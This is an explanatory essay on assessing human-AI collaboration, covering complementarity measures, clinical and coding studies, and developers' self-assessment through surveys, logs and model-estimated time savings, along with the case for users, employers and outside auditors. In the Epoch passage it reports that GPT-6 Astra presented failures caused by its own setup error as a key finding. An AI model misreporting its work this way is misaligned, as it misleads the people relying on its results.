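# Who should assess human-AI collaboration, and the problem of self-assessment

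## What is assessed when people work with AI, and by whom

Human-AI collaboration is work that people and AI models do together. A radiologist reads a scan alongside a program's suggested diagnosis, a programmer lets a coding agent write part of an application, or an office worker edits a letter that a chatbot drafted. The people and models involved form a human-AI system. Developers are the companies that build the models and the products around them. Deployers, such as hospitals and other employers, put those products to use, and users work with them. Any of these parties can assess the collaboration, as can independent auditors and government regulators. They can reach opposite verdicts on the same work without anyone making a mistake, because they may be answering different questions.

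### Nature and effectiveness

The nature of a collaboration is how the person and the AI divide the work, how far the person relies on the AI, and whether human review is real or only nominal. Its effectiveness is how their joint results compare with those of a stated alternative, such as the person working alone.

Blog posts are an everyday example of how the nature of a collaboration can be measured. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, measured how its users produce blog posts and articles. In the median chat conversation that produced one, the user and model went back and forth 13 times. In Claude Code, a product that leaves more of the work to the model, the median session for similar requests contained one human prompt. These figures show how the work was divided, but not which posts were better. They also leave out work done outside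 the logged session, since a user who sends one prompt may spend the next hour rewriting the text somewhere else.

One example of assessing effectiveness is research on replies to patients' messages that a language model drafts for a clinician. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 such studies, from 2023 to 2025. Raters often found the drafts at least as good as clinicians' own replies. In live pilots, though, clinicians seldom used the draft function and nearly always had to edit the drafts. Many clinicians felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent. Feeling less burdened is different from saving time, and people also misjudge how much time they spend.

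The right measure of effectiveness depends on the kind of collaboration. *Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Fragiadakis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) sorts collaborations by whether the human leads, the AI leads, or both lead in a continuing exchange. It lists separating individual from joint contributions among the main difficulties of evaluation. It is hard to tell from a log whose idea a sentence was, even when the log shows who typed it.

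### The three-way comparison

Assessing effectiveness fully requires results on comparable tasks from the person alone, the AI alone, and both together. Complementarity means that the two together outperform either one alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it in terms of error. If L_H, L_AI and L_HAI are the errors of the human, the AI and the team on the same set of cases, complementarity requires L_HAI < min(L_H, L_AI). Many researchers call this "synergy" and use "augmentation" for the weaker result that the team outperforms the person alone.

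Whoever chooses the comparison shapes the conclusion, even when every number is correct. Suppose a clinician working alone gets 70 of 100 cases right, the AI alone gets 80, and the clinician with the AI's advice gets 76. The clinician gets six more cases right with the AI than without it, but four fewer than the AI gets alone. A company selling the software would naturally report the gain, while a manager who wants to cut the clinician's hours would report the loss.

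The totals do not show how the four cases go missing. Here is one way the 100 cases could fall out, if the clinician first gives an answer, then sees the AI's, then decides:

| Clinician's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | 58 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 76 |

The AI's advice corrects eight of the clinician's errors and turns two right answers into wrong ones, a net gain of six over the clinician alone. The clinician catches ten of the AI's errors but overrules it 14 times when it is right, a net loss of four compared with the AI alone. A clinician who always knew whether to trust the AI's answer or their own would have reached 92.

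Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of this. If the shared answer stands whenever the person and the AI agree, complementarity holds if and only if the person corrects more of the AI's errors than they introduce by overruling correct advice, and the advice corrects more of the person's errors than it causes. When the AI alone is more accurate than the person alone, the first condition is enough to determine whether complementarity holds. The worked example fails that condition because the person corrects ten of the AI's errors but introduces 14 by overruling correct advice.

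They applied the framework to seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw AI advice and then decided, and found complementarity in three. A study of 12 radiologists reading knee MRI scans closely matches the worked example: the radiologists were right 76% of the time alone, the AI 80%, and the two together 77%. The radiologists kept a right answer against wrong advice 202 times and overruled right advice 238 times. They gave up a right answer for a wrong one only 21 times, so their problem was relying on the AI too little, not too much. Seven orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays did better with the AI, scoring 79% alone and 88% with it, while the AI alone scored 78%. That study used only 12 images, and five of the seven studies, including the knee study, used a simulated AI. The counting method is still useful, because the same table shows how people rely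 on the AI and provides the effectiveness figures.

### Two studies with opposite results

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, argue that an organisation should keep a human-AI workflow only if it outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone. They reanalysed two medical studies, one of chest X-rays and one of melanoma, that recorded the model's own predictions and clinicians' judgements of the same cases with and without AI support. The data covered six settings and 8,723 reads, where a read is one clinician's judgement of one case. Khosravi and Huo scored each read as 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of disease and y is 1 if disease was present and 0 if not, so confident correct answers score highest.

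Assisted clinicians scored higher than clinicians alone in all six settings, by 0.0024 to 0.0836, but lower than the model alone in all six, by 0.0143 to 0.0328. Two of the gains over clinicians alone, both for chest X-rays read with the patient's history, are small enough to be noise. The shortfalls against the model are more certain, as each is close to twice its standard error or more. Some clinicians saw the same case more than once, which may have influenced their later judgements, and all the results come from reader studies, not hospital practice.

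*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a coding benchmark, produced the opposite pattern, with people and AI together outperforming either alone. Forty-five students and recent graduates, all regular users of coding agents, each attempted four programming tasks, two unaided and two with GitHub's Copilot assistant. They passed 18.89% of tasks unaided and 31.11% with Copilot, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.007). Copilot alone, running the model Claude Sonnet 4, passed 0.67%.

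Half of that result follows from how Luo and colleagues chose the tasks. They admitted a task template only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of its instances and every other leading model they tried solved at most 10%, so an AI working alone could hardly have done well. They also included tedious components to slow down purely manual work, which favors collaboration in the comparison with humans working alone. The models were the leading ones that Copilot's agent mode supported in late July 2025, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a task that needs a human today may not need one after the next model. CentaurEval is good evidence that complementarity is possible on tasks of this kind, but it was not designed to measure how common such tasks are in ordinary programming.

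*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a study of stock-ordering decisions, does report complementarity. Human-AI teams scored 0.534 on average, against 0.484 for the better of the human-only and AI-only results. But assessors choose what counts as working "alone", and in this study a conventional optimisation program fed into every condition, including the one labelled human-only.

The pattern seen in medicine is also the usual one across the wider literature. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the results. Human-AI combinations beat humans alone by 0.53, a medium-sized gain, but fell short of the better of human or AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, so more than nine in ten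 comparisons could show that AI helped people but not that people held the AI back. The studies that did test the AI alone may differ from the rest, and results varied widely between experiments. Teams did better when the person and the AI took different sub-tasks, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for future experiments, not as proof of a cause.

### Recovering the missing comparison

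The problem is worse outside experiments, where an organisation that runs a human-AI workflow sees how its cases turn out but not how they would have gone with either the person or the AI working alone. It can find out only by having a person or a model do the task again. Khosravi and Huo call this a replay and devised a method, TEAM-DESIGN, for allocating a limited replay budget.

The method starts with a small pilot in which all three arrangements handle every task. From the pilot the assessor learns to predict the missing results and estimates how narrowly the workflow beats each alternative. Every later task then gets two probabilities, one of a human-only replay and one of an AI-only replay. Leaving aside upper and lower limits, each probability is

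q = √(λs / (ηd²c))

where s measures how hard the missing result is to predict, d is the distance between the workflow's estimated gain and the gain the organisation requires, and c is the cost of the replay. The term λ shifts effort toward whichever comparison needs more evidence, and η keeps total spending within budget. Replays therefore go where a prediction would be unreliable, where the contest is close, and where a replay is cheap.

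For tasks without a replay, the assessor uses the prediction. The assessor uses replayed tasks to correct the estimate, weighting each correction by the inverse of the task's probability of being replayed, so if one in five tasks of some kind is replayed, each correction counts five times. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. The workflow passes only if the lower confidence bounds of both gains exceed their thresholds.

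In simulations where one comparison was much harder than the other, TEAM-DESIGN correctly detected that the workflow beat both alternatives in 77.1% of runs. Neyman allocation, a standard method that takes more measurements where outcomes are most uncertain, did so in 65.1% at the same cost. When the comparisons were equally hard, Neyman allocation did better, with 44.4% against 39.1% for TEAM-DESIGN. Khosravi and Huo have tested TEAM-DESIGN only on synthetic data and on an adjusted version of the chest X-ray study. The method also requires an assessor who can order staff to redo work without AI, which in practice means the employer or someone with the employer's consent.

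### Why testing the model alone is not enough

Most published AI evaluations test a model alone and compare its score with a human's. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that these tests don't measure what users need to know. They would keep standalone tests as the cheapest of three tiers. The other two would be tests with stand-ins for human users, for quick design work, and trials with real participants before deployment. Part of their case is that benchmarks that pit models against people steer the industry toward replacing workers. Their narrower claim, that a model's solo score leaves out how people use it, doesn't depend on that argument. They also match measures to types of work. When the AI recommends and a person decides, for instance, they would measure how well the person judges when to override it. When the AI decides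 and a person supervises, they would measure how many errors the supervisor catches and how long the supervisor stays attentive.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 1,298 people in the UK assessed medical scenarios at home, either with one of three language models or by any means they would normally use, mostly web searches. Given the full written scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. People using their usual methods had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one than those assigned a model.

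In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. Users then omitted many of the models' correct suggestions from their final answers. The models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict these failures.

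The models in the trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the reason for the gap remains, because a test that gives the model a complete case written by doctors cannot show what a worried patient forgets to mention. "AI alone" was also never a real option for these patients, because they had to describe the problem themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues concede that trials with people are slow and expensive, and that participants vary, above all in their skill at working with AI. They argue that having each person work both with and without AI can account for much of this variation, and that using simulated users can reduce the cost. But when Bean and colleagues replaced the participants in their trial with simulated users, the simulated users did better than the real people, and their results tracked the real ones only weakly. Kulveit and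 colleagues accept that simulated users are suitable for early screening but cannot replace a trial.

### The four assessors

Developers can study their products in use, often across very large numbers of people. Users and their employers can judge the specific work that users do with AI. Independent auditors, including evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assess a system from outside and have no stake in the result. Regulators act for the public with legal powers, and how some laws apply depends on the part a human plays in a decision.

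Older industries classify assessors by their relation to what they assess. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the vocabulary of testing and certification, defines a first-party assessment as one done by the person or organization that provides the object of the assessment or is that object. A second party, such as a customer, has a user's interest in the object. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. A consultant whom the provider hires and controls still counts as a first party.

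In practice, people use the terms "independent" and "third party" more loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that companies sometimes call their internal audit teams "independent", and *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that some people call a hired consultant a third party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reserves "third party" for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire, including regulators and journalists. Sources also disagree about how to classify regulators. *Outsider Oversight* treats the US Food and Drug Administration as a third party when it reviews a medical AI tool, whereas ISO/IEC lists regulators that protect consumers among second parties, because they represent users.

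Raji and colleagues conclude that labels matter less than who selects the assessor, who pays, who grants access, and who decides what to publish. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) accordingly grades independence in steps, with self-review the lowest. A second team under the same management comes next, then a separate organisation that the audited party pays, which is how most third-party algorithm audits work today. The highest step is an auditor that someone else appoints and pays and that has enforceable access rights.

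### Self-assessment arises twice

If the object of assessment is an AI product, the developer is the first party and a hospital that buys it is the second. If the object is the human-AI system, both meet ISO/IEC's definition of a first party, because the developer provides part of the system and the hospital, as the user, is part of it.

A hospital that tests whether its radiologists do better with a new program is checking its supplier, its own staff, and its own decision to buy. A disappointing result might reflect badly on the software, the radiologists, or the manager who signed the contract. A programmer who says that AI doubled their output is grading their own work. They may overstate the gain to justify using the tool, or understate it to claim the credit or avoid suggesting that the tool could do the job alone. The developer of the tool has a simpler interest in reporting large gains,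 because they help sell the product.

A single study can contain both kinds of self-assessment. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to records of their sessions and found that those who delegated most to the model were the most optimistic about their own careers. Anthropic says the respondents do not represent the general population. The answers may be sincere, but neither party was a disinterested judge of the collaboration, because the users were describing their own position and the model's developer was collecting the descriptions.

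### Four tests for any assessor

An assessor first needs information about the system and its results. A developer has the logs but usually not the outcomes, while a hospital has the outcomes but knows little about the model. An outsider has only what the others share. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats access to the model, data and computing power as resources that jointly determine what an auditor can find, and notes that AI firms are reluctant to grant access. Assessing a human-AI system also requires access to people at work and to comparable work done without the AI.

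A competent assessor can turn the information available into a sound finding, and a public mandate does not guarantee that competence. Raji and colleagues recount that the US standards institute NIST tested facial recognition software regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It started measuring them only after an outside audit had exposed them, and then found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified. Assessing human-AI collaboration requires experimental skill and knowledge of the work itself. Bean and colleagues needed seven doctors to write the scenarios for their study and settle the right answers.

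An assessor has an interest in the result if it has any reason to prefer one finding, whether or not it acts on that reason. ISO/IEC distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another party's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A body can have one without the other. For example, a campaign group that takes no money from developers may still strongly prefer one finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safeguards used in finance, such as public registers of conflicts of interest and waiting periods before staff move between auditor and audited company.

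Accountability for error concerns what happens to an assessor that gets it wrong. Auditors of listed companies in the United States answer to a public oversight board. A hospital that trusts a bad tool must deal with the misdiagnoses, and a developer that exaggerates its tool's benefits may lose customers who notice. These errors are hard to notice, though, because a workflow in daily use leaves no record of how the same cases would have gone without it.

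## The case for assessment by developers

A company that runs an AI model has more records of how people work with it than any other assessor can collect. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people for one study of programming with Claude Code, while the trial by Bean and colleagues, large for an experiment, had 1,298 participants. A developer can also test a model on its own staff before release and change the product as soon as it finds a fault. When Anthropic introduced Clio, its tool for analysing conversations, it reported that Clio was already helping to improve its safety measures.

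Developers also see changes early. In the agenda for its institute on AI's effects on society, Anthropic says that software engineering jobs are already changing inside the company, and promises to publish what it learns so that governments and other outsiders can prepare.

Developers can let outsiders study the underlying records, but the process is slow. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the groups received only the totals. Anthropic's own researchers reword their questions over several weeks until the answers make sense. Because every new set of results needed a privacy review, the outside groups couldn't do this and practised instead on WildChat, a public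 collection of chatbot conversations. People use chatbots more casually in WildChat than they use Claude, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic dropped one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected the wording had misled Claude.

The same pilot weakens the claim that outside research must expose users. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the results and failed. Insiders also see less than one might assume, because Anthropic's researchers don't read the conversations either when they use this tool.

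### What industry told the US government

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI companies accountable. It received more than 1,400 comments, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of the resulting report, lists the main reasons commenters offered for internal assessment: it finds risks and limitations, builds a company's own competence, and gives independent evaluators something to examine.

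The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, asked policymakers to "encourage self-assessments by internal teams". The US Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Technology Association and the Developers Alliance thought that voluntary commitments would be enough. OpenAI also favoured voluntary commitments, such as testing before release. Under a voluntary system, each company decides whether to have an outside audit. Anthropic, another developer, by contrast recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This would happen through the standards institute NIST or through access for researchers.

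Other submissions concerned secrecy. In the full report, NTIA cites the International Center for Law & Economics, which warned that a duty to disclose could reveal trade secrets and have a "chilling effect". The law firm DLA Piper added that more transparent models are easier for bad actors to manipulate. A related argument is that confidential assessments can be more candid, because a team that expects a regulator or a competitor to read its notes has a reason to leave out its doubts or play down a failed test. This holds only if staff feel free to criticise the product in front of their employer.

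In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation responded to NTIA's recommendations by arguing that businesses should spend their money on AI developers and engineers, not on "more auditors and lawyers". Omaar also considered voluntary frameworks better suited to a technology that changes quickly.

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, made a more limited claim in a guide that NTIA quotes. It said developers were "best positioned to assess" a model's capabilities and limitations, but deployers were best placed to assess the risks of a specific use, provided that developers gave them the necessary information. This division weakens the case for developers assessing human-AI collaboration, which always involves a specific use. NTIA warned that developers may know too little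 about where customers use their products and may therefore make inaccurate claims. It recommended a mix of internal and independent evaluation, and thought that legal requirements might be necessary to hold companies accountable for their choices.

### Confirming and supplementing internal work

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) describes a role for outside assessors in a system that developers run. The Forum is an industry body whose members build the most advanced models. The report covers tests for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and excludes general performance evaluations, but its reasoning applies more widely.

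The Forum wants third parties to "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes. Third parties can confirm a developer's findings by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or checking whether its conclusions follow from the evidence. They can also test the same claims with their own methods, which the Forum calls robustness assessment, or provide expertise that an internal team lacks. If a developer claimed that its AI saves time, a third party could rerun the developer's calculations to confirm the claim, or time people with and without the AI as a robustness assessment.

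The Forum gives several reasons for keeping internal teams at the centre of assessment. These teams know their systems and development processes deeply, while few outside organisations can yet do this work rigorously and securely. Without technical standards, different assessors' results are also hard to compare. The Forum would give assessors only the minimum information they need, to protect things such as training data. In its account, developers decide when to bring in outsiders, and how deeply to involve them, based on what they expect to produce the most useful results.

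This last point leaves much of the control with the assessed party. The Forum also acknowledges that repeating a test often reveals problems, including errors in how the original team ran it and biases in its scoring. This is a good argument for confirmation, and it means that an internal team can know a system deeply and still make ordinary mistakes.

### Asking staff and customers

Surveys are the simplest method that developers use to study human-AI work. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, survey respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work and getting 50% more done. They estimated that these figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier.

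Anthropic published the questions as the *Claude at Work Survey*. Respondents chose from eight answers about their productivity instead of giving a percentage. One answer was for getting less done, one was for no significant change, and six were for gains of different sizes, up to more than 100%. Someone whose output had halved would give the same answer as someone whose output had fallen slightly. The averages are also approximate because the bands were 20 points wide.

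In almost every category of task the survey covered, staff reported spending somewhat less time on average and producing considerably more. But some people spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug or clean up its code. Respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without it, including convenient internal tools and exploratory projects. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work.

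Anthropic is open about the survey's weaknesses. It recruited 68 respondents through posts on internal message channels and 64 by writing directly to 207 people, so staff with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Respondents had to recall their productivity from a year earlier, which invites error. They also had to give their names, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may have exaggerated the benefits of their employer's product. An outside evaluator could have promised them anonymity more convincingly.

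As a check, Anthropic compared the answers with a count of merged pull requests, which are changes to code that a team has accepted. The count per engineer per day rose by 67% when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. This is a measurement rather than an opinion, but it doesn't show that the engineers produced more value. Anthropic had explained why in a study published a week earlier. If a programmer uses Claude to write ten pull requests in a day and nine are minor documentation changes, the count is a poor measure of how much they achieved.

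Developers can survey their customers and link the answers to usage records, as Anthropic did in a survey it launched in April 2026. In that survey, 86% of respondents said that AI had made them faster, 82% that it had widened the scope of their work, and 69% that it had improved the quality. Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period it sampled. This made the usage records more reliable, but it probably also removed people who had tried Claude and found little use for it. Most respondents (68%) also said they learned more with AI, but Anthropic cautions that people can believe this while losing skills.

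### Reading the logs

Usage logs don't depend on anyone's memory. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. On average, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 per transcript, and the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. People may send fewer messages because Claude needs less correction or because they check its work less.

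Anthropic also found that the share of transcripts in which staff built new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%. The way it sampled the two periods shows only the mix of tasks, so staff didn't necessarily build more features in total.

The method is much the same for customers. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions about each, such as what task the user is working on. Software tallies the answers or groups similar ones, drops small groups to protect privacy, and passes the totals to the researchers. In its January Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) used this method to separate "automated" conversations, in which users hand over a task with little further input, from "augmented" ones, in which they learn, get feedback or refine the work together with Claude. Augmented use of the chat product rose by five percentage points between August and November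 2025, to 52%, while automated use fell by four, to 45%. Anthropic suggested that new product features might explain the change. A developer could test such an explanation by giving a feature to some users and not others, but outsiders can't run that experiment without the developer's help.

These numbers depend on how accurately Claude reads the conversations. In its guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic warns that Claude will give an answer even when a conversation contains no basis for one. For example, it might infer a dislike of exercise from a request for book recommendations if asked about the user's attitude to running. It will also find a problem in every conversation if asked to. Anthropic's original validation found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. But that check covered only the topics of conversations, and Anthropic tells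 researchers not to rely on it for judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which are harder to make and matter more when assessing whether a collaboration is going well.

### Asking the model how much time it saved

Neither surveys nor counts of messages measure a speed gain directly. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), the company tried to do so by having Claude make the estimate. It sampled 100,000 conversations from its chat product and gave Claude two prompts about each. One asked how many hours a competent professional with the right knowledge and tools would need to do the work without AI. The other asked how many minutes the user had spent, allowing for reading, typing, thinking and any directly relevant work outside the conversation. The time saved is

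saving = 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI)

Claude estimated that some users took 11 minutes to finish curriculum-planning tasks that would otherwise have taken 4.5 hours, a saving of about 96%. Across all the conversations, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and the typical saving was a little over 80%, equivalent to working about five times as fast. Savings varied from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

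Anthropic tested Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI. It first reworded the prompt and compared the answers on 1,800 conversations. The answers agreed closely, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale. It then gave Claude the titles and descriptions of 1,000 real programming tasks with known completion times. On the same scale, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual times, while the programmers' estimates reached 0.67. The programmers had the advantage of knowing the code. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

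Correlation tests whether Claude ranks tasks in roughly the right order, but the size of the saving depends on the times themselves. Suppose Claude estimates that a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 80%. If the work would have taken only 50 minutes without AI, the saving is 60%. If the user also spent 40 minutes instead of 20, because they checked and rewrote the answer, the saving is 20%. The correlations would look the same if Claude made these errors consistently. Neither test covered the estimate of time spent with AI.

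Anthropic names unseen work as the study's most notable limit. The study also lacked real-world data to validate Claude's estimates, and it could not account for cases where the AI's work was worse than a professional's. People probably choose tasks where they expect Claude to help most. Randomised trials have usually found smaller savings (56%, 40%, 26% and 14% in Anthropic's examples), and one found that AI slowed people down. Several of these trials tested older models, however.

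Anthropic's two studies also imply different gains, though they covered different people and tasks and so don't contradict each other. If Claude made 59% of an engineer's former workload five times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole workload would take about 53% of the original time, enough to raise output by 89%. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of 50%. The calculation is a reason not to read a fivefold speed gain on selected tasks as a fivefold gain across the whole job.

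Anthropic then estimated the effect on the whole US economy. It weighted the savings on each task by the time workers in an occupation spend on it, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of total wages. Assuming that everyone adopts current models over ten years, it calculated that labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year. Anthropic presented this as an exercise, not a forecast. Two months later, it accounted for how often Claude failed at tasks, and the figure fell by roughly half, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

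### Control over the question, the data and the publication

The main objection to all these studies is that the developer chooses what to ask, which data to use and which results to publish, so it can shape the findings without falsifying any numbers. The advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC argue more broadly, in a document that NTIA cites, that relying on internal audits in practice strengthens the leading companies and weakens regulators. Sponsored research in other industries also tends to favour the sponsor, and language models tend to favour their own output, which matters when Claude grades work done with Claude. Anthropic partly agrees, acknowledging that analyses published by AI companies "often answer the lab's questions".

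Developers can reasonably reply that they publish their methods, which others can then use on their own data. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applied Anthropic's definition of time savings to 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's own technical staff. METR used OpenAI's GPT-5 instead of Claude to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. It calculated the time spent with AI from the logs, by counting every ten-minute window in which the person typed a message, instead of having a model estimate it.

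The results ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 times as fast, depending on the person. METR treats them as a "soft upper bound" on the real gain. In most of the 34 cases where staff had made their own estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI, the model's estimates were longer. For one person, work they would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time in a small sample, so a large speed gain could produce a much smaller value gain. METR also notes that a researcher who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall. The exercise somewhat supports the developers' case, because the published method was good enough to reuse and METR encouraged developers to run similar studies on their own staff. But METR could not check Anthropic's 80% figure this way, because it studied different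 people doing different work.

Developers can also release data. Anthropic published the totals from all three studies in its 2026 pilot, so anyone can recalculate the percentages. The contracts left the outside groups free to publish inconvenient findings, and Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and delegated consequential work in more than half. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

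Anthropic nevertheless kept considerable control. It chose groups that it already knew, paid for the analysis, and excluded business customers, whose use of AI is especially relevant to work. It removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended categories in each study, giving the researchers a reason each time, and asked them to correct some of their descriptions of its tool. No outsider saw any of the conversations. The groups controlled the questions but relied on Anthropic for the data and on Claude to interpret it.

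| Part of a developer's study | What outsiders can check | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | The questions, the answer scale and the stated recruitment method | Whether the answers match the work |
| Estimate of time saved | The prompts, the formula and how the method performs on their own transcripts | The true saving for the developer's users |
| Categories drawn from logs | Percentages and trends in the released totals | Whether the model sorted each conversation correctly |
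| Choice of what to publish | The studies that appear | The studies and results that the company held back |

Reputation is harder to assess as a safeguard. Anthropic publicly halved its own productivity estimate and reported that some staff lost time cleaning up Claude's code. A company concerned only with promotion would probably have done neither. A developer that wants governments and customers to believe its later findings has good reason to admit weaknesses in its earlier ones. But a false claim damages a developer's reputation only if someone discovers it is false, and the last column of the table lists where discovery is least likely.

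Legal liability has the same weakness. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* lists "making unfounded claims" among the things AI companies should face consequences for. In NTIA's scheme, disclosure supports independent evaluation, which provides the basis for liability, so the threat of liability can't replace outside checks. The threat is also weak against studies like these. If a company publishes a number as its model's own estimate and lists the limitations, the claim is hard to prove false in court, and a company that doesn't publish an unfavourable study makes no claim at all.

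## The case for assessment by users and their employers

A developer's records of a collaboration stop when the session ends. The people who did the work, and the organisation that paid for it, see what happens next, such as whether someone had to rewrite a letter or whether a program crashed. They also know what the work was for. An AI summary of a meeting may be good enough for a colleague who missed it but useless to a lawyer who needs to know exactly who agreed to what. A mistake that the colleague could clear up in a short conversation might lose the lawyer a case. Nobody can tell from the summary alone which standard applies.

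Employers can also ask staff to do comparable work with and without AI, as methods like TEAM-DESIGN require, and they know what the work used to cost. Because they pay for the licences and the mistakes, they have a financial reason to assess the collaboration accurately.

### Testing AI on one's own work

Public benchmarks test AI on tasks that users and their employers didn't choose. Most cover narrow tasks such as fixing bugs or solving maths problems, according to *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Epoch proposed instead picking tasks that people do regularly at work, testing how well AI does them, and repeating the test as models improve.

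In October 2026, Epoch reported giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch's requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, and a reader who had never run such an experiment might have believed it.

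Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models the following month and graded their work by hand. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index would have been little help in choosing between them for Epoch's work. The choice of standard also mattered, because two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but not as well as an employee would.

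An organisation's average scores can stay low while AI takes over more of its work if it drops each task from the assessment once AI masters it. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task before publishing its October results because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch also had the models work alone, so its scores don't measure how much a flawed draft helps an employee who then corrects it.

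### A company that ordered a doubling of output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its research and development staff a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 pull requests and logs of AI use. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

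The company reached its goal in the tenth month, judging by a simple count of pull requests. The average active programmer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But that count includes the effect of everything else that had changed since early 2025.

To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after they started using it, then adjusted for the change in output among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If a new user went from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those coworkers went from 20 to 24, AI would have multiplied the new user's output by 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25. By this method, they found that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a programmer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use.

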